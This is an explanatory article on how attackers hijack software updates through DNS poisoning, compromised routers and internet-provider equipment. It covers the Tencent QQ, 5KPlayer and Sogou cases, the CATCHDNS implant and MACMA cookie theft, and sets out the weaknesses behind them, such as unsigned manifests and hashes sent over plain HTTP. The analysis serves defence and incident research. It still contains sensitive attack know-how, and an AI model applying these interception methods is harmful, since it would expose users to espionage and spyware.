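# Hijacking of software updates from inside internet providers and network devices

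## How a software update can be intercepted

From 2020, routine updates to Tencent QQ, a popular Chinese chat program, installed spyware on the computers of selected users in mainland China. The security company ESET (2023) attributed the spyware to an espionage group that it calls Evasive Panda, but could not tell whether the attackers had broken into the update servers or altered the traffic on its way to users. Security firms have since described a number of similar attacks, many of them by groups that they call China-aligned. The attacks exploit the ordinary update process, in which a program contacts its maker's server, checks for a newer version, downloads it and runs it. Package managers and the tools developers use to download AI models work in much the same way. Anyone who can insert a false reply into the exchange with the server can choose what the program installs, without the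 user clicking on anything.

### An update, step by step

Tidemark, a note-taking program invented for this example, checks for updates each time it starts. The user has version 4.2, and the maker has just released version 4.3.

The updater contains the name of the maker's update server, but computers reach one another by numerical IP address. To get the address, the user's computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that answers queries in the Domain Name System (DNS). Most computers use whichever resolver their router assigns, and the query usually travels unencrypted, so an attacker who sees it can send back a false address. This is called DNS poisoning. The attacker's machine at the false address, which impersonates the update server, is called the hijacking node. Encrypted DNS queries can prevent some of these attacks, as can DNSSEC, a system of signatures on DNS records that the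 Singapore regulator IMDA recommends as a defence. How much they prevent depends on where the attacker is in the network. Whether a false address leads to damage depends on how much proof the updater requires from the machine it reaches.

Tidemark next requests the update manifest, a small file that lists the newest version, the address of its installer and the installer's hash. If the updater uses plain HTTP, the request and reply cross the network as readable text, and nothing in the reply proves who sent it. The hijacking node can return its own manifest, which lists a nonexistent version 4.4 and links to a malicious installer. The security firm Volexity found the same pattern in every program whose updates Evasive Panda abused in a 2023 campaign. Each program used HTTP to request a short text file containing a version number and a link, and received a forged file in reply.

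HTTPS is HTTP inside a connection that the TLS protocol encrypts. Before any data passes, the server must present a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms that the holder of a given key controls a given domain name, and prove that it holds the key. The hijacking node cannot do this for Tidemark's server unless an authority has wrongly issued a certificate to the attacker, so a properly written updater breaks off the connection when a false DNS answer sends it to that node. But TLS does not protect the files stored on the server. If someone has altered the manifest on the genuine server, users receive the altered version over a valid connection. Signing the manifest covers that case too. The maker signs it with a private key kept away from the web server, and every copy of Tidemark contains the matching public key, so the updater can reject a manifest that anyone else wrote.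 The manifest also needs an expiry date, or an attacker could replay an old one and keep the user on a version with known flaws.

The updater then fetches the installer from the address in the manifest. This requires another name lookup and another request, giving the attacker another chance to interfere. The link can look legitimate. When ESET studied the hijacked updates of Sogou Pinyin, a Chinese typing program, the forged instructions pointed to a file on Sogou's own domain, and the attackers redirected the request for that file as well. The program's log would have shown a download from Sogou.

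Before running the installer, Tidemark checks its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte changes the hash, and nobody can in practice build a different file to match a given hash. Suppose the genuine installer's hash begins 7c1e. If an attacker swaps the installer but leaves the manifest alone, the updater computes b09d from the malicious file, finds 7c1e in the manifest and deletes the file. But the manifest came over the same unprotected connection as the installer, so the attacker can also forge the manifest and put b09d in it. The hashes then match, and the updater runs the malicious file. The check establishes only that the file matches the manifest, and the attacker supplied both. ESET found that the real QQ updater had this design, with the hash in the same reply as the download instructions.

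The updater needs to get the hash in a way that prevents the attacker from changing it. If Tidemark fetched its manifest over HTTPS, or checked a signature on it, the installer itself could safely travel over plain HTTP, because any swap would produce a mismatch. Linux distributions use signed package indexes to do this for thousands of files at once. A signature gives wider protection than HTTPS, as a 2026 attack on the Windows backup program AOMEI Backupper showed. Attackers altered a configuration file on the maker's servers to include a link to their package and a matching hash, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). Users' computers fetched the file over HTTPS, and the attackers' package passed the hash check.

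In code signing, the maker signs the installer, and a certificate ties the signing key to the company's name. The signature is part of the file, so the updater can check it regardless of the route the file took. The updater has to verify that the signature is valid and belongs to Tidemark's maker, because attackers can obtain their own certificates. The programs in Volexity's investigation did not properly validate installer signatures. Either proper validation or HTTPS would have defeated the poisoned DNS answers.

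Checking signatures can catch some malicious installers but not others, as two cases from 2026 show. Intruders changed download links on the official site of JDownloader, a download manager, but the Windows files they substituted lacked the signature its maker always applies, according to Hackread's *Hackers Hijack JDownloader Site to Deliver Malware Through Installers*. SC Media's *DAEMON Tools installers compromised in new supply chain attack* reports that the malicious installers on the official site of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program, carried valid signatures. An updater's signature check would not have detected them.

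Last, the updater runs the installer. If the updater runs under the user's account, the installer gets the user's rights, which are enough to read that person's documents, saved passwords and browser sessions. Many updaters instead run as a system service so that they can replace program files without a prompt, and an installer they start can change the whole machine. Attackers who start with only the user's rights can also gain administrator rights. The installer for NSPX30, a spying implant that ESET analysed, used several known tricks to bypass the Windows prompt for administrator rights. Once the file is running, antivirus software is about the only obstacle left, and NSPX30 could add itself to the exception lists of several Chinese antivirus products.

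### Where the attacker sits

An attacker's network position, meaning the point on the path where they operate, determines how much of this they can do and to how many people.

| Network position | Traffic within reach | Possible victims |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | Traffic of nearby devices, once the attacker's machine poses as their router | Devices on one Wi-Fi or office network |
| Router or firewall | Everything entering or leaving the network behind it; only name lookups if the attacker merely changed the DNS settings | Every device in a household or organisation |
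| Internet provider | Customer traffic that crosses the compromised equipment | Potentially many thousands of customers |
| Server's host | Requests to that server from anywhere, already decrypted | Every user of the program |

An attacker on the local network, at the router or at the provider can see little more than the names and addresses of the servers, because TLS hides the contents of the traffic. TLS hides nothing from an attacker at the server's host, because the encrypted connection ends there.

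A single router serves few people, but attackers can change many routers. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, found that intruders had altered the DNS settings of home routers with weak passwords, probably after infecting a device inside the home. Each router then gave the address of a false DNS resolver to every phone and computer that joined its Wi-Fi. At its peak, the attack affected more than 700,000 IP addresses a day, according to IntelFusions' *Router DNS hijacks hit up to 700,000 Chinese IPs a day* (2026).

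A user can avoid a bad DNS setting by choosing a public resolver such as Google's, but this does not stop an attacker inside the provider's equipment, because queries to Google cross the same equipment. In the provider case that Volexity investigated, users of public resolvers received false answers. Volexity's chief executive, Steven Adair, explained in remarks reproduced by TechSpot that the attackers had compromised the infrastructure carrying the traffic, not the provider's DNS servers.

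Attackers may also infect only some of the computers they can reach. Espionage groups tend to select particular victims from the traffic. In an earlier case that ESET describes, more than 100,000 users in its data had software from BigNox, a Hong Kong company, but only five received malware through an update. The AOMEI attackers instead served malware to every computer that checked for updates, but only for five to ten minutes at a time, according to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026).

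### Interception or a compromised source

An adversary-in-the-middle (AitM) sits on the path between two computers and can read, change or answer their traffic. An attacker-on-the-side can see the traffic and add to it but cannot stop the real reply. Because a computer generally accepts the first well-formed reply and ignores the next, the forged reply has to arrive first. It often does, since the attacker is usually closer to the victim than the real server is. A tool on the path may also depend on its reply arriving first. CATCHDNS, an implant that Volexity recovered from a firewall, watched for DNS queries and unencrypted web requests that matched its settings and sent the client a fake reply. Volexity's description includes no step that blocks the real reply.

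In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with the software at its maker, its host or its distributor, and the network delivers the tampered file unchanged.

These attacks look much the same on the victim's computer, where a genuine updater contacts the correct domain name, downloads a file and runs it. The IP address can reveal DNS poisoning, because the updater connects to the hijacking node, whose address does not belong to the software maker. But if an attacker rewrites HTTP replies in transit, the computer's records show the maker's real address, as they do when the server itself is compromised. A recording of the network traffic could reveal a race between forged and genuine replies, because it would contain two replies to one request, but few computers keep such recordings.

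Comparing victims can help show where an update was tampered with. AOMEI at first blamed tampering in transit. Researchers at the software company ManageEngine objected that two infected machines, in different countries and on unrelated networks, had fetched the malicious content over HTTPS from AOMEI's own servers, which an attacker on one network path could hardly have arranged.

One group used both routes, a tampered installer and DNS hijacking, within days of each other. The Hacker News' *QuickFox Supply Chain Attack Delivers FDMTP Backdoor via Trojanized Windows Installer* (2026) reports that Fortinet, a security firm, found two lines of code added to the installer of QuickFox, a VPN program for Chinese users abroad. The code led to a backdoor known as FDMTP, but only on computers running at least one of 26 listed programs, including Git and Visual Studio Code. On 1 July 2026, three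 days after QuickFox released a clean version, ESET saw a component of Sogou's typing program launch the same backdoor. ESET's *SlippyNunchucks hijacks Sogou Input Method’s brand promotion mechanism to distribute malware* (2026) traces this to DNS hijacking of a plain HTTP request. The request fetched settings for promotional vocabulary rather than an update, and the forged settings made the program save malicious files where its own components would run them.

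According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned Group Abuses Sogou Input Method to Deliver Malware* (2026), ESET first suspected an exploit and still does not know where the hijacking took place. The attackers may have altered router settings, placed an implant on routers or intercepted traffic at a provider. Tencent, which owns Sogou, moved the requests to HTTPS in late October, which protects against all three.

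### What investigators can see

Most of the evidence comes from telemetry, the records that a security firm's products send back from customers' computers. These records can show which program downloaded which file, from what address and when. They cover only that firm's customers and don't show what happens to traffic after it leaves the computer. In the NSPX30 case, ESET saw from telemetry that infections began when legitimate programs fetched updates over HTTP, but it never found the tool that intercepted them. ESET suggests that there was an implant on the victims' routers or gateways, but calls this speculation.

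Passive DNS records are archives of past DNS answers collected by sensors on various networks. Analysts can use them to check whether an IP address belonged to a software maker on the day of an infection, as ESET did for the QQ downloads. The records are much less useful for finding poisoned answers, because a false answer that reaches only one network may never pass a sensor. Evasive Panda, for example, directed its attacks at specific victims between November 2022 and November 2024, according to findings by the cybersecurity company Kaspersky summarised in The Hacker News (2025).

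ESET found a copy of EdgeStepper, an implant for routers and similar devices, on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. By analyzing it, ESET learned how the implant forwards DNS queries to the attackers. ESET could not determine from the file how the attackers had got into the devices, but thinks they probably exploited a software flaw or a weak password.

Incident response best shows where in the network an attacker is, because investigators work inside the victim's network and can trace traffic outward. Volexity first suspected the victim's firewall, then established that the false DNS answers came from further upstream. It contacted the provider, and the poisoning stopped as the provider rebooted equipment and took parts of its network offline, but nobody identified the compromised device. Without a provider's cooperation, a security firm can say little about whether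 that provider is compromised. TechRepublic's *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates* quotes a researcher who did not know whether the group had entered other providers, because outsiders have trouble telling.

Analysts usually start from the malware to identify the attackers. ESET attributed the QQ campaign to Evasive Panda with high confidence because the attackers had deployed only MgBot, a Windows backdoor that, as far as ESET knew, no other group had used. This evidence is weaker when firms disagree about who uses a tool. Darktrace, another security firm, linked FDMTP to the group Mustang Panda with moderate confidence, but ESET saw no overlap in its own data and tracks the operators separately as SlippyNunchucks. Firms also name groups and malware from their own records, so Volexity calls Evasive Panda StormBamboo and MgBot POCOSTICK.

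"China-aligned" means that a group's targets and tools fit the interests of the Chinese state. It does not imply evidence of an order, a payment or a chain of command, and it is weaker than "state-sponsored", the term The Hacker News applies to Mustang Panda. ESET bases its assessment of SlippyNunchucks partly on the victims, connecting the group's interest in gambling companies with China's restrictions on gambling. The method of attack does not show whose interests an attacker serves. Whoever changed the DNS settings on Chinese home routers sent people to gambling and phishing pages, and Google has not linked the AOMEI attackers to any country or known group.

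## Evasive Panda and the Tencent QQ updates, 2020–2021

In January 2022 ESET noticed that a legitimate Chinese program had downloaded an installer for MgBot, Evasive Panda's Windows backdoor, while updating itself. ESET searched its telemetry and found similar downloads from 2020 and throughout 2021. The affected users in China were in Gansu, Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces, and most victims were members of one international non-governmental organisation (NGO) that works in two of those provinces. One other victim was in Nigeria. Facundo Muñoz, who investigated the case for ESET, would describe the organisation only as a "high-profile international NGO" in The Record's *Chinese-speaking hackers compromised Tencent app to spy on nonprofit, report says*.

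MgBot consists of a core program and plugins that the attackers send as needed. ESET lists plugins that can log what a user types into QQ, copy QQ's message history, take data from the messaging app WeChat, and steal passwords and cookies from browsers and email programs. Others can record sound, copy clipboard text, and collect files from hard disks and USB sticks, choosing them by size and by keywords in the file name.

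It is unclear how much the attackers collected this way. Muñoz told The Record that the installer was detected and deleted as it arrived, and he judged the attempts unsuccessful. But ESET itself reported MgBot and its plugins on victims' machines, which is hard to reconcile with his remark unless the installer was deleted on only some of the computers.

On the victims' computers, the downloads looked genuine. Tencent's own components requested them, most often QQUrlMgr, the updater of the QQ client for Windows, and the file came from a web address under Tencent's qq.com domain. The telemetry also included the three IP addresses, on three different networks, that users' computers had obtained for that domain. Passive DNS records matched all three to the domain, which is evidence against DNS poisoning of the download, but not against a rewritten HTTP reply. However, QQUrlMgr requests instructions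 from a different Tencent host before the download, and ESET lists no IP addresses for that exchange.

### How the QQ updater checked its downloads

ESET worked out the update process by reading QQUrlMgr's code. The program contains the address for update checks in obfuscated form and sends its request there over plain HTTP. The server replies with a short structured document that specifies which file to download and run, along with the file's expected MD5 hash. Tencent encrypts this reply with a version of the Tiny Encryption Algorithm and a 128-bit key.

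QQUrlMgr decrypts the instructions, downloads the file over unencrypted HTTP and runs it if its MD5 hash matches the value in the instructions. ESET mentions no check of a publisher's signature.

The encryption is the only obstacle to an attacker here that the Tidemark updater, with its plain HTTP manifest, did not have. It is weak because the same key encrypts and decrypts. QQUrlMgr needs that key to decrypt Tencent's replies, so Tencent built it into the program, and everyone who installed QQ received a copy. ESET found the key there. An attacker who extracts it can read Tencent's instructions and write new ones that the updater will accept.

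After that the MD5 check fails as Tidemark's hash check did, because the forged instructions contain the hash of the attacker's own installer. The attack doesn't use MD5's known weaknesses, so a modern hash function would have failed too. Signed instructions would have stopped it, because the attacker couldn't have forged a signature with the public key in the program.

Four years earlier, *WUP! There It Is* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had demonstrated the problem in Tencent's web browser. Tencent also encrypted the browser's update replies with a built-in key, and on Android a reply could contain a link to the new version and its MD5 hash. The researchers forged replies and got the Windows browser to run a harmless program of their own, but they first had to make it fetch a vulnerable installer. On Android they could only prompt the user to install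 a separate app, because the operating system refuses to replace an app with one that carries a different signature. Citizen Lab reported the flaws to Tencent on 5 February 2016. Tencent acknowledged them and released new versions in March that fixed only some of the flaws, according to Citizen Lab's *Researchers identify major security and privacy issues in Popular China Browser Application*.

ESET thought the MD5 check strengthened the case for a compromised update server, because whoever sent the malware also had to supply the correct hash. But an attacker on the network path who had QQ's key could have supplied it too. The evidence doesn't prove that Evasive Panda had extracted the key by 2020.

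### The case for a compromised server

One of ESET's two hypotheses was that the attackers had broken into QQ's update servers. In that case they would also have needed a way to identify their targets, because ESET saw legitimate downloads over the same channel.

Attackers had used a very similar method against BigNox, whose program NoxPlayer runs Android games on PCs and Macs. ESET (2021) named the campaign Operation NightScout. The five ESET users who received malicious updates were in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Sri Lanka, and ESET found nothing that connected them. Like QQ's updater, NoxPlayer's sent a request over HTTP and received the installer's address, size and MD5 hash in reply. In September 2020 victims received malware from BigNox's own download server. Later the malware came from domains the attackers had registered to resemble the delivery network BigNox used, and ESET suspects the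 attackers directed victims there by altering the download address in BigNox's replies.

In the BigNox case, ESET could confirm that the malicious files were on the company's server, because it downloaded them from there to a test machine over HTTPS, and nobody on the path could have inserted a file into that connection. The files lacked the signature that BigNox put on its real updates, which suggested that the attackers had reached the systems that distribute the software but not those that build it. ESET had less evidence about the later downloads from the lookalike domains, but it considered interception unlikely because the victims were in different countries and the attackers already had access to BigNox's systems. BigNox first denied the intrusion, then called its denial a misunderstanding and said that it had moved its updates to HTTPS and added signature checks.

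ESET describes no such test for QQ, and the host that had supplied the malicious files was unreachable by the time ESET published. The BigNox case shows that attackers can break into an update server and still infect very few users. Attackers also tampered with updates at the server in the later Notepad++ and AOMEI cases. But selective delivery would look the same if the attackers were in the network, because they could see the victims' traffic and choose which requests to answer.

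### The case for interception

To support the interception explanation, ESET relied mainly on a case involving LuoYu, another Chinese-speaking espionage group, which mostly targets organisations in China, such as foreign diplomatic missions. Kaspersky's *WinDealer dealing on the side* describes a component of PPTV, a Chinese video program, that fetches updates from a fixed HTTP address. The file at that address is harmless, but on rare occasions since 2020 users have received LuoYu's backdoor, WinDealer, instead. Kaspersky also found message-board posts in which Chinese-speaking users reported malware with the same file name, in enough detail to identify it as WinDealer.

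WinDealer's communications were stranger than its delivery. A backdoor normally contains the address of a server from which its operators send commands. The latest sample that Kaspersky found in 2020 instead picked an address at random from two China Telecom blocks, one in Tibet and one in Guizhou province, which together hold about 393,000 addresses. (Kaspersky gives a figure of 48,000, which doesn't match the ranges it lists.) Any attacker is very unlikely to have controlled more than a small part of them. Another sample contacted a nonexistent address, a Microsoft web address with a dot missing, and still expected a reply in a set format.

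Kaspersky concluded that the attackers could see the traffic and answer it from somewhere on the path. WinDealer's messages begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, so equipment on the path can recognize them whatever their destination. The attackers can then send commands that appear to come from the random address WinDealer contacted, without having a server there. From the same position, they could answer an update request faster than the real server. They don't need to succeed every time, because an updater makes frequent requests and the attackers can keep trying until one of their replies arrives first.

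Researchers have only speculated about how LuoYu obtained such a position. Kaspersky suggested that the group might have used compromised routers in China Telecom's network or on the way to it, signals-intelligence methods unknown to the public, or law enforcement tools at the provider. The attackers targeted only unencrypted HTTP traffic, which may mean they could not break HTTPS.

ESET noticed that when the Chinese victims of the QQ campaign received MgBot, their IP addresses were in the China Telecom network that WinDealer used or in one other network. ESET called this a small coincidence. It deserves little weight, because China Telecom is one of the country's largest providers and any group of Chinese users is likely to include many of its customers. The victim in Nigeria is harder to explain if the attackers were inside one Chinese provider, although a request from Nigeria to a Tencent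 server in China might have crossed that provider's network. ESET does not discuss this.

An attacker could also have been on the victims' own routers. In April 2019 ESET (2019) saw the Windows client of ASUS WebStorage, a cloud storage service, create and run a backdoor called Plead on computers in Taiwan. The security firm Trend Micro had linked Plead to the espionage group BlackTech. The client requested updates over HTTP, received a version number and a download link, and ran the downloaded file without checking who had made it. In a traffic recording that ESET obtained, the attackers had replaced the link with one to a malicious file on a compromised Taiwanese government domain.

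Most of the affected organisations had routers from the same manufacturer, with administration pages reachable from the internet, and Trend Micro had reported that the group behind Plead broke into vulnerable routers. ESET therefore thought that interception at the router was the most probable explanation, and that a compromise at ASUS was less likely but still possible. Four years later, in the QQ report, ESET wrote without qualification that BlackTech had carried out the attacks through compromised ASUS routers. In 2019 it had not named the router maker or described an implant on a router, so the case is a slightly weaker precedent than the later wording suggests.

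ESET also considered the possibility that Evasive Panda had access to an internet provider's backbone equipment, which would have let it answer the HTTP requests itself or change packets in transit. ESET noted that the group had recently broken into a telecommunications company in Africa. Symantec's *Daggerfly*, which uses Symantec's name for the group, dates the first signs of that intrusion to November 2022, after the QQ activity that ESET had seen. The attackers stole passwords and installed MgBot plugins to gather information, but Symantec reports no tampering with customers' traffic. The intrusion is evidence that the group was interested in telecoms companies, but it has no direct connection to the QQ updates.

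### Why ESET could not decide

ESET concluded that it could not "prove or discard one hypothesis in favor of the other". A copy of the update instructions might have helped, but the company never obtained one, genuine or malicious. It based its diagram of how a server compromise could have worked on telemetry and the code of QQUrlMgr, and warned that the diagram was pure speculation. For QQ, ESET had neither a recording of an altered reply, as in the ASUS case, nor malware it had fetched from the server itself, as in the BigNox case.

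ESET asked Tencent whether the full address from which the malware came was legitimate, but Tencent could not confirm that it was. A clear answer would not necessarily have shown whether attackers had compromised Tencent's servers or intercepted the traffic. Intruders on a server can add a file at an address that the company never used, and attackers on the path can answer a request for a file that does not exist. Kaspersky had found a program, weakly linked to LuoYu, that repeatedly requested a file from the site of the Chinese search company Baidu at an address that normally had nothing to download. Tencent's logs of what its servers sent to the affected users would probably have been more informative, but ESET does not mention seeing any.

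Volexity later confirmed that Evasive Panda had intercepted updates through an internet provider in 2023. This makes interception more plausible for QQ but doesn't prove it, because the 2023 attack used false DNS answers that led to the attackers' server, while the QQ downloads appeared to come from Tencent's own addresses. Volexity presented its finding as confirming ESET's proposal, but ESET had not chosen between its two explanations.

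Evasive Panda continued to abuse QQ in campaigns between November 2022 and November 2024. According to Kaspersky's *Evasive Panda APT poisons DNS requests to deliver MgBot*, the group placed fake updaters in the installation folders of several programs, including QQ, and the programs' own components ran them. Kaspersky does not know how the first malicious file reached the victims. It also found false DNS answers for legitimate websites, and suspects an implant either on equipment at the victims' internet providers or on the victims' own routers or firewalls.

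## The compromised internet provider of 2023

In mid-2023 Volexity responded to several incidents in which it found malware linked to Evasive Panda across the victims' networks. The Windows computers had MgBot, the backdoor from the QQ campaign, and the Macs had another backdoor called MACMA. The investigators had difficulty at first working out how the malware had arrived, but eventually established that someone was changing the answers to DNS queries for particular domains that programs contacted for updates.

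ESET had to reconstruct the QQ attack from records of past downloads. Volexity was investigating while the false answers were still arriving, so it could look for their origin. It published its findings in August 2024.

### From the firewall to the provider

Volexity had good reason to suspect the first victim's firewall before it traced the false DNS answers to the internet provider. A firewall at the edge of a network handles the DNS queries that leave the network, and Volexity had already seen a different group forge answers from that position. Volexity doesn't describe the test that ruled out the firewall. One method is to record traffic between the firewall and the provider, where an answer forged upstream would already be false.

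The false answers stopped immediately when the provider rebooted equipment and took parts of its network offline. The timing is strong evidence that the attackers were working through the provider's equipment, because an implant on a victim's firewall or at another carrier further upstream would have kept forging answers once the connection was back. The attackers might have noticed the investigation and withdrawn, but in that case they were probably watching the provider's network.

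Volexity concluded that the attackers could control the provider's "DNS infrastructure". The attackers must have been changing traffic as it crossed the network, because the false answers also reached users of public resolvers. TechRepublic interpreted Volexity's conclusion to mean that they had compromised a DNS server, but that would not explain how the false answers reached those users.

The provider updated some components and left others offline, so when the poisoning stopped, it was unclear which device had caused it. Rebooting also erases malware held only in memory, so the repair may have destroyed the best evidence. Volexity could not confirm how the DNS answers were altered, and nobody has explained how the attackers got into the provider's network.

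Volexity has not named the provider and, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Deliver Malware via ISP-Level DNS Poisoning*, shared no information about the targeted organisations. It responded to several incidents but describes discovering the poisoning in only one, and it does not make clear whether all of them involved the same provider. It is also not known how many other customers received false answers, since most households and small firms have nobody who would have noticed.

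Paul Rascagneres, one of the Volexity researchers, told TechRepublic that the attackers had probably done some reconnaissance to find out which provider the victim used. If so, they chose the victim first and broke into the provider to reach it. That would be a lot of work to reach one organisation, but the attackers could reuse their access to the provider's equipment against any other customer.

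### The 5KPlayer update

Rascagneres listed six programs whose updates the attackers had targeted: 5KPlayer, a video player; Quick Heal, an antivirus product; the Sogou typing program; Rainmeter, which customises the Windows desktop; the disk tool Partition Wizard; and software from Corel, best known for its graphics programs. Several of these have users in many countries, whereas the QQ campaign had depended on a program used mainly by Chinese speakers.

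Volexity used 5KPlayer to show how the attack worked. Each time the player starts, it checks for a new version of YoutubeDL, a separate tool it uses to download videos from websites. It checks by requesting a configuration file over plain HTTP. If the file lists a newer version, 5KPlayer downloads the package from the address in the file and runs it.

The attackers controlled the provider's network, so they could answer the DNS query for the update server with the address of their own server in Hong Kong. 5KPlayer then requested the configuration file from that server and received a modified copy, which indicated that an update was available and linked to a YoutubeDL package on the attackers' server.

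The package contained YoutubeDL's own code, but the attackers had inserted instructions in the middle of one of the upgrade's files, starting at line 164. These instructions downloaded a PNG file that contained MACMA if the computer was a Mac and MgBot if it ran Windows. TechRepublic describes the package as a real update with the attackers' payload added, so the user may not have seen anything break that would make them suspicious.

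Volexity saw the attackers adapt their method to several programs, some of which took more steps than others. They also poisoned the DNS answers for some legitimate domain names that the malware later contacted for instructions. On the victim's network, an infected computer would have appeared to be talking to an ordinary website, and a list of known malicious domains would not have caught it. But once the provider had removed the attackers, any malware that depended on those names would have reached the real websites, which had no instructions for it. WinDealer, LuoYu's backdoor, similarly relied on its operators' ability to intercept its messages.

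### MACMA and the theft of browser cookies

Google first described MACMA publicly in 2021, after attackers had used it against visitors to the Hong Kong websites of a media outlet and a pro-democracy labour and political group. According to TechRepublic, MACMA can log keystrokes, record the screen and sound, steal files and give its operator a command line on the infected Mac. Google did not attribute the attack to a known group.

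By the time of Volexity's investigation, MACMA's developers had replaced its network protocol, reorganised parts of the program and added features that made it more convenient to operate. Volexity also found that the newest version shared significant code with GIMMICK, a malware family it had described earlier. TechRepublic links GIMMICK to StormCloud, Volexity's former name for Evasive Panda.

Symantec also connected MACMA with Evasive Panda because MACMA shared code and infrastructure with the group's other tools. Symantec had found no match for the shared code in public repositories, so unrelated developers are less likely to have copied it from the same open-source project. The evidence that Evasive Panda was behind the provider intrusion comes mainly from the malware that the false answers delivered, because no one recovered a tool from the provider's equipment.

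On one infected Mac, the attackers then installed a Chrome extension that Volexity calls RELOADEXT. Chrome keeps its list of extensions in a settings file, along with check values calculated from the contents. If a program changes the settings without updating the check values, Chrome overwrites the altered settings. The attackers' installer calculated the correct values, so Chrome accepted the new extension. The hash in QQ's update instructions had the same weakness, because an attacker could calculate a correct value for it too.

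The extension's stated purpose was to open web pages in a mode compatible with Internet Explorer, which was odd on a Mac because Microsoft had abandoned the Mac version of that browser many years before. It actually copied the user's browser cookies, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers' Google Drive account. This traffic would have looked much like ordinary use of Google Drive to anyone monitoring the network.

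Websites use cookies to recognise users who have already logged in. Someone who copies one can often enter the account without a password or a second login step until the session expires. Volexity writes in its summary that the extension took mail data, but mentions only cookies in its technical analysis. Both could be true if the attackers used the cookies to read the victim's webmail, but Volexity doesn't describe this.

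### CATCHDNS on a firewall

Volexity could not tell how the attackers had altered the DNS answers on the provider's equipment, but suggested that a tool like CATCHDNS would have been well suited to the task. Volexity had recovered this Linux implant from a Sophos XG firewall in an earlier case. Its developers designed it for devices that most of a network's traffic passes through. It needs a common packet-monitoring library and could run on any Linux device that supports that library.

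CATCHDNS contains the attackers' settings for each target in encrypted form. When it starts, it writes them to disk, loads them into memory and deletes the copy on disk. Volexity intercepted these copies before the program deleted them, and so learned what the attackers had configured each sample to do.

CATCHDNS forges a DNS answer whenever the domain name in a query matches the name in its settings. For unencrypted web requests, it can also return a complete page of the attackers' choosing. The attackers can restrict this to requests from one IP address or with particular headers, the lines in which a browser identifies itself and describes its request. They can also limit how many times it happens, after which the victim sees the real site again, so an administrator who tries to reproduce the problem may find nothing wrong.

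One set of recovered settings redirected a Microsoft domain that Windows computers contact automatically to test their internet connection. Volexity doesn't explain why the attackers chose this domain, but redirecting it would have sent Windows computers behind the firewall to the attackers' server without anyone opening a browser. The same settings did not limit the forged web pages to a particular website.

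In the firewall case, the attackers used CATCHDNS to add a message to the pages people were reading, telling them to update their browser. Users who agreed downloaded a malicious file. The attack on 5KPlayer and the other programs worked without tricking the user.

The version of CATCHDNS that Volexity analysed is hard to reconcile with the 2023 attack at the provider. Its restriction to a single IP address applies to web requests but not to DNS queries. This matters little on a firewall, because everyone behind it belongs to the same organisation. On a provider's router, the program would have sent the false answer to every customer whose query for the chosen domain passed through, but Volexity describes poisoning aimed at target organisations. The attackers may have had a more selective tool, the Hong Kong server may have filtered its visitors, or other customers may have received malware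 without anyone reporting it.

Volexity's report attributes the tool CATCHDNS to DriftingBamboo in its main text but to Evasive Panda, which Volexity considers possibly related, in its technical appendix. The main text is probably right, because it identifies the firewall case and refers to a May 2023 presentation in which Volexity discussed the tool. Duo's *Chinese Threat Group Compromised ISP to Deliver Malware* also describes DriftingBamboo poisoning DNS in 2022 after exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Sophos firewalls.

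Security Affairs' *Chinese DriftingCloud APT exploited Sophos Firewall zero-day before it was fixed* quotes Volexity's original account of what appears to be the same group under an older name. In that account, the intruders used a victim's firewall to change the DNS answers for the victim's own websites. They captured the passwords and session cookies of the sites' administrators and used the cookies to get into the administration pages. If CATCHDNS belonged to this group, no one has recovered the tool Evasive Panda used to forge DNS answers at the provider.

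### Poisoned answers in Türkiye, China and India

Evasive Panda continued to use DNS poisoning after the provider had cleaned up its network. In research dated June 2025, Kaspersky traced a campaign by the group from November 2022 to November 2024, which began before Volexity's incidents and ended more than a year after them (Paganini, 2025, *Evasive Panda cyberespionage campaign uses DNS poisoning to install MgBot backdoor*). The victims were in Türkiye, China and India, and some of their computers remained compromised for over a year.

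Some victims received a malicious file named as an update for SohuVA, a video program from the Chinese company Sohu. Kaspersky's telemetry linked the file to a Sohu address. Kaspersky thinks the attackers may have poisoned the DNS answer for that address while SohuVA's genuine updater was checking for a new version, but it calls this an educated guess because it does not know what triggered the update.

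The group also put fake updaters, like the one in QQ's folder, in the folders of iQIYI, another Chinese video service, and IObit Smart Defrag, a program that reorganises hard disks. This is weaker evidence of interception than the 5KPlayer case, because either a hijacked update or an intruder already on the computer could have put the files there.

Kaspersky had better evidence of poisoning at the next stage. The first malicious program requested what looked like a PNG image from dictionary.com, a real online dictionary, over HTTP. The file contained encrypted code for the next step of the infection. Kaspersky found that the victims' computers received false addresses for dictionary.com and fetched the file from the attackers' servers. So even if the first program arrived by some other route, the attackers had to forge DNS answers to finish installing MgBot.

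The request for the image also included the computer's Windows version number. Kaspersky suspects that the attackers used it to decide which malware to send, much as they had chosen between MACMA and MgBot for users of 5KPlayer. The malware then appears to have encrypted the downloaded code with a Windows function so that analysts could not decrypt a copy of the file on another machine. Kaspersky could not get the code from the attackers' server, but it did capture later stages of the infection. It attributed the campaign to Evasive Panda with high confidence, based on the group's methods and the MgBot implant installed at the end.

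The false address for dictionary.com varied with the victim's location and internet provider. Kaspersky considers two possibilities, that the attackers were in the providers' equipment or in the victims' own routers or firewalls, and either could explain this variation. If many unrelated customers of one provider had received the same false address, that would point to the provider, but Kaspersky gives no such figures. It says that the question needs forensic work at both the providers and the victims.

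One of the four servers that Kaspersky says the attackers used for the interception has the same IP address as the Hong Kong server to which Volexity traced the poisoned answers in the 2023 case. This is the one direct connection between the cases, and it makes it more likely that the two firms were looking at parts of the same operation. It doesn't show that Kaspersky's victims used the compromised provider, since false answers from many networks can lead to one server. Kaspersky does not mention the overlap.

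### Other groups on carrier-grade routers

Other China-linked groups have also taken control of large routers, some of them inside telecommunications companies. The best-known is Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telecoms companies. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the router maker Cisco, investigated the intrusions. Salt Typhoon usually got into Cisco devices with stolen login details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salt Typhoon Exploited Cisco Devices With Custom Tool*. It then used the network equipment to collect information.

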